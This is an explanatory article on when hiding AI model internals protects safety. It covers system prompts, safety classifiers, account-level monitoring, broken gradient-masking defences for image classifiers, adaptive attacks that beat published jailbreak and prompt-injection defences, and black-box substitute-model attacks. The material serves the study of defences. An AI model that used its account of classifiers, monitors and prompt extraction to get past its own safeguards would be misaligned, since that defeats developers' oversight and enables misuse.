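# When hiding model internals protects safety and when it only delays attackers

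## What do AI developers hide, and why do security engineers distrust secret designs?

Security through obscurity is the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Cipher designers, and later computer network designers, have argued against it for well over a century, and many use the phrase as an insult. Companies that build AI models nonetheless hide a great deal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest language models on their own computers and let customers use them only through a chat page or a programming interface. Customers do not see a model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model) or most of the safeguards against misuse.

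Developers keep some of this secret out of ordinary commercial caution and some for safety. A developer that does not want its model to help anyone make a nerve agent may hide its safeguards because it expects attackers to have a harder time getting past what they cannot see. That is probably true, but how much harder, and for how long, depends on what the developer hides and how much of it an attacker can learn by asking the model questions.

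### A request on its way through a chatbot

Take an airline that has built a customer-service assistant on an AI developer's model. A passenger types a question about changing the name on a ticket. Before the question reaches the model, the airline's software puts a block of instructions in front of it, the system prompt, which sets out the assistant's job, the fare rules and the subjects to leave alone. The passenger normally never sees this text. (When a developer runs its own chat service, it writes the system prompt itself.)

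The request may then go through a safety classifier, typically a separate and much smaller model that scores, say, how likely the text is to be a request for help with a weapon. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the request. Developers often publish the broad categories they screen for, but rarely the classifier, its threshold or its training examples. Some developers instead use a probe, a small detector that works on the main model's internal activity. The passenger cannot tell which of these checks the system uses, if any.

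Next comes the model itself. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit. If the logit of token $i$ is $z_i$, the probability of that token coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The passenger gets the chosen tokens. The many thousands of scores behind each of them stay on the developer's machines, although some programming interfaces return the probabilities of a handful of the likeliest tokens.

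A second classifier may check the reply, sometimes while the model is still producing it, and cut it off. To the user, a refusal often looks much the same whether it came from the model or from a classifier. The developer also keeps a log that ties each exchange to an account, so that staff or software can search thousands of exchanges for patterns that no single message would show. This is called account-level monitoring, and users learn of it, if ever, when their account stops working.

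Security researchers classify attackers by how much of the model they can see. An attacker with white-box access knows the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's output would shift with each small change to the input. The attacker can use gradients to adjust an input step by step toward one that breaks the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. If this includes score access, the outputs contain probabilities or logits, so the attacker can tell whether the latest change helped even when the attempt failed. With decision-only access, the attacker sees only the final answer or that the system blocked the request, and can't tell whether a failed attempt came close to working.

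*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine learning defences, treats black-box access as a matter of degree. The degree depends partly on how many queries the attacker can make and whether the attacker has the training data. Access can also differ within one product. A customer might get probabilities from the main model but only a yes or no from the classifier in front of it. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but success against black-box attackers does not prove that it will withstand white-box ones.

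### Keys and designs

The classic argument against secret designs comes from the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs, whose *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six rules for the ciphers an army uses in its telegrams. The second rule is that the system must not require secrecy, so that no trouble follows if the enemy gets hold of it. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant keeping the material parts of the system secret (tables, dictionaries, mechanical devices), not the key.

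The reasoning was practical. The French army used a code dictionary, which everyone who sent or received messages had to have. Even if every clerk was loyal, the enemy could get the book in any engagement where one of these people took part. Kerckhoffs's third rule dealt with the remaining secret, the key, which correspondents must be able to remember without written notes and change whenever they like. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the two rules together as advice to give any security system as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

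Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the idea most briefly in what is now called Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system." His 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* uses this as a working assumption, while acknowledging that real codebreakers often do not know the system. Shannon defended the assumption partly by arguing that it is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because a designer has to expect the system to be discovered eventually.

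If a codebreaker does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message, Shannon counts the choice of type as part of the key. Keeping the design secret may add little protection. Here it multiplies the possibilities by three, while keeping the key secret multiplies them by 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, even in a simple substitution cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another.

A good key has to be hard to guess and also hard to work out from the messages people send with it. Simple substitution has a large number of possible keys, but people solve it as a newspaper puzzle because every line of ciphertext carries traces of the key. By Shannon's figures, 15 letters of intercepted text usually leave many plausible solutions, and 50 letters usually leave only one.

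Computer scientist Ed Felten observed in a 2008 comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's information-security centre, that one can calculate the odds of an adversary guessing a random key but has no hope of doing so for a design. An engineer who relies on the key at least knows how big the risk is.

A leaked design is also harder to replace than a leaked key. Someone whose key is stolen can make a new one without anyone else having to do anything. But if security depends on a secret design and the design is stolen, everyone who uses it loses protection at once, and somebody has to invent, test and distribute a replacement.

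Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in their 1975 design principles, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005), that when protection rests on keys rather than the mechanism, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that hiding a flaw makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. The US National Security Agency resisted open cipher designs for decades but now protects classified information with the public Advanced Encryption Standard, as Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* points out. Simson Garfinkel, who co-wrote one of the books that spread the slogan against obscurity, cautioned in a comment under the CERIAS post that published code is safer only if people take the time to audit it and somebody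 fixes what they find.

### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues' guide brought this tradition into machine learning. Other researchers had quickly broken most published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. Some of those defences had done little more than make gradients less useful to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even against black-box attackers. They do allow the defender to keep a small secret if there is an efficient way to replace it after a leak and if it is non-extractable, meaning that an attacker who can query the system should not be able to learn anything about it.

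According to the guide, a defence can acceptably keep its random numbers secret if it draws fresh ones for every input and the defender assumes that the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output is not an acceptable secret, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

A long random password passes both tests. Its owner can change it in a minute, and a failed login rules out only one of an enormous number of possible passwords.

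A system prompt makes a much worse secret. It is easy to replace, but the new text generally has to do the same job as the old one, so an attacker who has read one version can guess most of the next. Extraction is a bigger problem because the prompt is given to the same model that answers the attacker's questions. The model can repeat the prompt, and even when it does not, the instructions shape every reply, much as a substitution key shapes every line of ciphertext.

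Replacing a model's weights does not undo their theft. A developer can spend months and a lot of money training another model, but whoever stole the old one can still run it indefinitely, with no classifiers or logs. Weights are better protected against extraction through the model's replies, because each reply reveals very little about billions of numbers. Still, an attacker with enough replies may be able to recover part of the model or train a rough copy of its behaviour.

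This is not a reason for developers to stop guarding their weights. The two tests apply to secrets that a defence relies on while attackers can query it freely. If stolen weights can't be replaced, that is a reason to spend more on protecting them, and to test safeguards without assuming that attackers will never have the weights.

### When hiding works

Schneier (2003) wrote in *Internet Shield* that secrecy mostly contributes to a false feeling of security. The CERIAS post doesn't go that far. Its writer had helped popularise "no security through obscurity" in talks in 1990 and a book in 1991, but later came to think that people were misusing the phrase. Hiding a system's details increases the work an attacker has to do, which is one goal of security. It can also expose attackers, because those who don't know the layout have to probe the system, and defenders can watch for that. The post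 even says that most current systems rely on obscurity and that it works, in the sense that flaws attackers haven't found yet aren't doing any damage.

The same post acknowledges that security that depends mainly on a secret is brittle, and that an owner who tries to keep a known flaw quiet indefinitely will generally fail against determined opponents. The author wants several layers of protection, so that the system can survive the discovery of any one flaw, and accepts secrecy as one of them as long as it is not the main one. Kerckhoffs would probably have disputed little of this. The disagreement is mostly about how much the extra work is worth, which varies from one system to the next.

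Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, opens *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) with two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships." His model sorts disclosures into four cases, depending on how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders, for instance by showing defenders how to fix a flaw.

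| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Programmers who publish their code and generals who hide their minefields can therefore both be acting sensibly. Much of the difference between them is how often an attacker gets to try. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the same theory, illustrates this with a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but if he has friends within earshot, the next one walks around it. Hiding the pit helps less when attackers try more often, learn more from each attempt and can more easily share what they learned.

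Assaults on a walled city were rare and expensive, and the survivors had trouble passing on what they had seen. Computer attacks take few resources, and attackers can share what they learn instantly. In 2001, Swire cited more than 10,000 attacks a month on US military systems. A hacker with many copies of a program can set off every trap in it without losing anything that matters.

A defender can get around this by filling in the old pits and digging new ones at random, so that every attack is like a first attack again. Swire thinks that changing a key or a password works for the same reason. Surveillance is another exception, because a burglar can walk past a concealed camera without discovering it, whereas falling into a pit reveals the pit. The same camera can therefore go on working through any number of burglaries.

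The model is loose, and Swire conceded to Adam Shostack on Shostack + Friends Blog that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, raised a more basic objection in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list. He argued that attackers mostly find flaws by studying their own copy of a program rather than by probing somebody's live system. They control that copy entirely and can return it to any earlier state as often as they like. Aitel acknowledged web applications as one of the few exceptions, because they run on somebody else's computers.

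A closed AI model is that exception on a very large scale. By Swire's three questions, a public model interface belongs with the firewall rather than the military base. People can attack it repeatedly, because anyone can open an account, a short query costs very little, and a script can send thousands of them overnight. They can learn from each attempt, because the reply usually shows at once whether it worked. They can also pass on what they learn. People post jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent) on public forums, and an input that works from one account will often work from another because the developer serves the same model to everybody.

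Aitel's distinction also works partly in the developer's favour, however. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can experiment in private for years, but one who works through an interface has to use the developer's machines, which log every experiment, and an account that the developer can close. The developer can also change a classifier between attempts, which makes the attacker's notes out of date. In Swire's terms, a classifier is a pit, since a blocked request shows where it is, and account-level monitoring is closer to a hidden camera. The details of the monitoring will therefore probably stay secret longer than the behaviour of the classifier.

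### Preventing, raising the cost, postponing

Secrecy sometimes prevents an attack. A random 128-bit key does so for all practical purposes, because guessing it would take too much computation and a well-designed system does not leak it. As long as nobody steals them, closed weights prevent an outsider from retraining that model on a private machine to remove its refusals.

Sometimes secrecy only makes an attack more expensive. An attacker who cannot see a model's scores will generally need more queries than one who can, and will need them again for each new target. Whether the added expense matters depends on the original cost, since a tenfold increase might deter a serious attacker if the attack cost a million dollars to begin with, but will not if it cost five.

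Sometimes secrecy only postpones the attack. A hidden design may work very well until somebody figures it out, but that person can then tell everyone else. Later attackers don't have to repeat the work of discovery, so an estimate of the effort the first break took can be badly misleading about the second.

Some authorities argued that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to the rescue. Also, once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later message in the same key. Changing the key would help, but Kerckhoffs doubted that an army could count on doing so in the middle of a long campaign. An AI developer is better placed because it can replace a classifier for all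 its users without distributing anything to them. But it still has to notice the break and deploy the replacement before someone does the harm.

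## What happened to defences that worked by hiding gradients?

Image classifiers provide the longest record of what happens when a defence deprives attackers of useful information. From about 2015, researchers published many defences whose main effect was to hide gradients, and other researchers, who had the full designs, tried to break them. Very few of the defences survived. It is less clear how well they would have worked against an outsider who could only send queries.

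### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

Most adversarial examples are ordinary inputs with a small, carefully chosen change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the idea to 2004, when researchers found that a few edits could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. In photographs, the change can be too faint for a person to notice.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple reason why such faint changes are enough. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, always in the harmful direction, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. Because images have so many pixels, invisible changes to each one can add up to a large change in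 the total. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

In a network, the gradient tells the attacker which direction is harmful. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as a model with weights $\theta$ gets further from giving the input $x$ its correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

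$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This takes a single gradient computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although $\epsilon$ was fairly large (a quarter of the range from black to white). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on a stronger method, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps:

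$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ brings the image back within the test's limit on how far each pixel can differ from the original.

### A defence that only breaks the gradient

A toy classifier scores images of 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The score is the total brightness of the first 50 pixels minus that of the other 50, and the classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. One picture of a cat scores +2. The gradient of the score is +1 for each of the first 50 pixels and −1 for each of the others, so an attacker darkens the first 50 by 0.03 and brightens the rest by 0.03. This lowers the score by 100 × 0.03 = 3, to −1, and the classifier outputs "dog".

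Now the defender adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier adds them up. A pixel at 0.42 becomes 0.4, and so does a pixel at 0.421. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the rounding boundaries, such as 0.45, where it doesn't exist. An attack that follows the gradient never changes the image, so a defender who tested only with that attack would report perfect robustness.

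But the altered picture still works. If the brightness values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.03 pushes about 30 of the 100 pixels across a rounding boundary, and each crossing changes the rounded value by 0.1, so the total still falls by about 3. The attacker can find this picture by ignoring the rounding and using the gradient of the classifier behind it. An attacker with score access could recover the whole pattern without that gradient, in about 100 queries, by changing one pixel at a time by 0.1 and watching the total.

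Carlini and colleagues warn in their testing guide that masking gradients may stop one kind of attack without shrinking the set of inputs that fool the model.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually to get a smaller model. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned it into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the second network the same size as the first and, in both networks, divided every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before the usual conversion into probabilities.

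A high temperature spreads the probabilities out. The designers trained a first network at a high temperature, used its probabilities to label the training images, and trained a second network on those labels at the same temperature. They then ran the second network at $T = 1$. The attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They also reported that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$, and took this as a sign that the network had become smoother and less sensitive to small changes.

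Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attributed the defence's apparent success to numerical rounding. A network trained with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In their copy of the defence, the average size of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. When the defender resets the temperature to 1 after training, the top probability is so close to 1 that the other probabilities and the gradient round to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 again before computing it. With that change and two minor adjustments, Carlini and Wagner made the network output the digit they chose for 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network, though they note that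 this comparison isn't quite fair because they had tuned the attack for the distilled network.

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Both findings can be true, because a defence can stop many existing attacks and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

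Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), removed most of the remaining doubt with attacks that succeeded 100% of the time. The designers had found that higher temperatures gave more protection, but under the better attack, temperature had almost no relation to how much an image had to change (a correlation of −0.05). The paper also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, through a transfer attack that built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and used them on the distilled one. Distillation did add a little difficulty, because the examples had to fool the first network by a wider margin than usual before they all carried over. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) conceded that attackers could now evade the original method and proposed a variant.

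### Three ways to obfuscate a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that distillation's failure was part of a pattern. ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted nine defences whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

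They sorted the obfuscation into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. The attacker can deal with them by backward-pass approximation. Say the defence applies a cleaning step $g$ before the classifier $f$, and the step leaves images roughly as they were, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the whole system forwards as normal but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

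$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If $g$ changes the input more drastically, the attacker can replace it on the backward pass with any smooth function that resembles it. Each step is then slightly off, so the attack often needs more steps. One of the broken defences included a real version of the toy example, which reduced the number of colour levels in a photograph.

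Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be no good for the next. The attacker instead averages over many choices $t$ from the same distribution:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

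Setting $k = 10$ was enough to break a defence that randomly switched off neurons. The designers of the random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally "impossible." Averaging cut their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the classifier misclassified it in all ten trials.

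Random resizing draws fresh random numbers for every image, so it passes both of the tests that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret. It still failed to protect the classifier, which was easy to fool on average across those numbers, so an attacker only needed to know the distribution they came from.

The last kind, vanishing or exploding gradients, occurs when a defence runs a long chain of computation before classifying, for instance an optimisation loop that replaces the image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Over such a chain the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows without limit. Reparameterisation gets around the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave alone. The attacker writes $x = h(z)$, with a smooth $h$ chosen so that

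$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

and then adjusts $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$. Against Defense-GAN, which works roughly in this way, the idea was right in principle, since fooling images did exist among those the generator could produce. But the real defence did its clean-up imperfectly and altered even these images. Athalye and colleagues fell back on backward-pass approximation and succeeded only 45% of the time, which is their one partial break.

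| Defence | Gradient problem | Test images | Accuracy left under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
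| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The image sets and the permitted changes differ, so the rows are not a ranking. (ImageNet is a much harder collection of ordinary photographs.)

Adding thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, to adversarial training made networks much less robust than adversarial training alone. In its designers' tests, the combination had 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it didn't learn to withstand stronger ones.

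In their own tests, a white-box attack cut accuracy only to 80%, while a transfer attack, which uses no gradients from the defended network, cut it to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more about the network should do at least as well as one who knows less. When a white-box attack does worse, the likely cause is that the gradient it relies on is broken. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms, such as random guessing that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

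### Thirteen more

By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and close to none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from recent top conferences and circumvented all of them with familiar tools. Most of the defences added no robustness. Their designers had typically reused an attack that had broken someone else's defence without working out what would break their own.

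One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image change which values are kept and make the output jump. Its designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for the defence alone and 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively.

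Another defence seemed strong by accident. Its code took the exponential of each output and then the logarithm of the result. Mathematically, this returns the original number, but in computer arithmetic it made the gradients unstable. Removing that step broke the defence.

A third defence tried only to detect adversarial images, not to classify them correctly, on the theory that such images are unusually sensitive to random noise. Its designers reported a 71.4% detection rate. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another category and altered the attack image until its logits matched the ordinary image's, including under noise. The detector then caught none of the attack images, because it had learned features of existing attacks that new attacks didn't need to share.

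### Twelve defences for language models

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are the equivalent problem for chatbots. (A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.) *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences against them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of old attacks. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

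| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
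| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Each defence faced the kind of test its designers had used, so these figures are not strictly comparable either.

The attackers' access ranged from the full weights to only the finished text. One of the study's four attack methods used gradients. The automated attacker saw each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is more than most developers would show a customer. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest, some with very limited information and feedback, and collectively they broke every scenario they tried. On the subset where the study compares the two directly, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100%. The study dates from October 2025, and the language models that propose changes in such a search have improved a lot since.

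Attackers can often do without a language model's gradients, so hiding them may not stop an attack. Against RPO, an attack that used gradients succeeded 96% of the time, and a reinforcement-learning attack that didn't need them succeeded 98% of the time. Text is made up of separate words and tokens, and swapping one for another can change a model's behaviour unpredictably, so following gradients works much less well with text than with pixels. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend working with the text directly.

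Two of the twelve defences explicitly relied on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as evidence of tampering. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions again, the instruction presumably came from the outside material. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, partly by finding injections by chance that worked only in the first run. Full knowledge of the design raised the success rate to 95%.

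### Would an outsider have done as well?

The three re-evaluations mostly gave attackers access and resources that customers of a closed model lack. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues worked with the weights and the complete design, because the designers had claimed robustness against attackers who had both. The code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied in 2020 was public or available on request. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power and say they did not set out to measure how hard any defence is to break. Athalye and colleagues go further and argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

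That is the right attitude for testing whether a defence removes the inputs that fool a model. But it leaves out how much time and money the defence adds for an attacker who has to work through an interface, which a developer with a closed model might also want to know.

There are scattered signs that hiding a model's internals does hinder attackers. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks, so hiding its weights preserved 18 percentage points of accuracy against an attacker limited to transfer. On MNIST the figures were 89% and 95%. Attackers who did not know MELON's design did 19 points worse. One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke rebuilt each photograph from patches of clean ones, and they acknowledge that it may be stronger against someone who does not know exactly how it picks the patches. The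 attack on k-Winners-Take-All needed about two million evaluations of the model per image. An outsider who tried a similar attack at a tenth of a cent per query would pay $2,000 per image and might well be noticed.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single attack strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An attacker has to understand each defence first, and a secret design makes that harder.

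Other findings, however, suggest that attackers can succeed without a model's gradients. Adversarial examples built on an unrelated, undefended network defeated defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues observe that attacks using only scores, or even only final decisions, can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough. Biggio and Roli add that attackers always know something about their target. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal photographs knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals, and can train a substitute on similar pictures. Most of the human contestants' successes also came from people who had no access to gradients.

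Hidden gradients probably slow outsiders down, but none of these studies measured the delay properly, and it varies a lot from one design to another. The studies do rule out most designers' claim that the model itself had become hard to fool.

### Defences that need no secrecy

Adversarial training held up with everything published. Goodfellow and colleagues had used an early version, adding examples from the fast gradient sign method to the training data, which cut a network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training against a one-step attack turned out to offer little against stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues put the strong attack inside the training loop. Formally, they look for weights that minimise the loss under the worst permitted change $\delta$:

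$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" treats robust training as two nested problems. The inner problem is the attacker's: find a small change to the input that maximizes the network's loss. The paper approximates this with projected gradient descent. The outer problem is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds. Madry and colleagues released their code and invited the public to break the networks. Athalye and colleagues tried, but could not get the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy below 47%, in line with the original results.

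A classifier that is wrong more than half the time under attack is hardly secure, and progress since has been slow. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that adversarially robust models for CIFAR-10 keep between 27% and 64% accuracy under the standard attack suite. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% accuracy under attack for the strongest of the ten robust models it examined. Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images, scoring 82–94% in *VanillaBench*, compared with about 99.4% for leading undefended models. Training them takes longer because every step includes an attack, and Mądry and colleagues found that the network has to be considerably larger. The training also protects mainly against the type of change it used. For example, a network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited resistance to large changes to a few pixels.

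Randomised smoothing goes further and gives a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, add random noise to the image many times, and return whichever answer $f$ gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer comes up with probability at least $p_A$, and every other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then no change to the image smaller than

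$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the size of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length. With two categories, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius comes to about 1.16. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier and nothing about what the attacker knows. Like random resizing, the method uses fresh random numbers, but here the guarantee concerns the average answer itself, so averaging over the noise does the attacker no good.

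The guaranteed radius is small. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Accuracy on unaltered images was only 67% for the 0.5 result. The defender also has to estimate the probabilities by running the classifier many times per image, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Gaussian noise certifies only a round region measured by Euclidean distance, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, though researchers have extended the method to some other shapes.

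Both defences need a limit on how far the attacker can move the input. For pixels, that limit is artificial but easy to specify. But someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can send any text, and a completely rewritten request may work as well as one with two letters changed. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had trained language models on attacks prepared beforehand. The researchers note that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the search for attacks runs inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack that the search covers.

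## How do attacks work when the attacker sees only a model's answers?

An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its answers cannot compute its gradient directly. Instead, the attacker can train a similar model and use that model's gradient, estimate the real gradient from small changes in the scores, or work out the gradient's direction from yes-or-no answers. Researchers used all three methods against commercial image services between 2016 and 2018. For language models, most of the evidence concerns attacks that people develop on open models and then try on closed ones.

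### Training a copy to attack

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked a digit classifier on MetaMind, an online machine learning service. They had created the classifier by uploading 50,000 MNIST images, but MetaMind didn't tell them what kind of network it had built and returned only a label for each image they sent.

They started with 150 digits that the service had not trained on, asked it to label them, and trained a substitute network on the answers. So few images say little about where the hidden model switches from one digit to another, so the next step was to make more. If $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label the service gives to image $x$, and $F_{\tilde{O}(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label, each image produces a new one:

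$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde{O}(x)}(x)\big)$$

This moves each pixel by $\lambda = 0.1$ in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, where another label is likely to be most informative. Papernot and colleagues sent the new images to the service for labels, retrained the substitute and repeated the process. The collection doubles every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. They also tried sending random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing from it.

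The researchers then used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute to generate adversarial examples and sent them to MetaMind, which misclassified 84.24% of them. The substitute itself had only 81.20% accuracy on ordinary digits. Another substitute, which began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67%, yet MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. An attacker who wants adversarial examples can therefore use a copy far too inaccurate to sell, and does not need to recover the target's parameters.

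After 800 queries, adversarial examples made with a very simple substitute model fooled classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively. A more efficient way of choosing queries raised the rate for Google to 97.72% with 2,000 queries.

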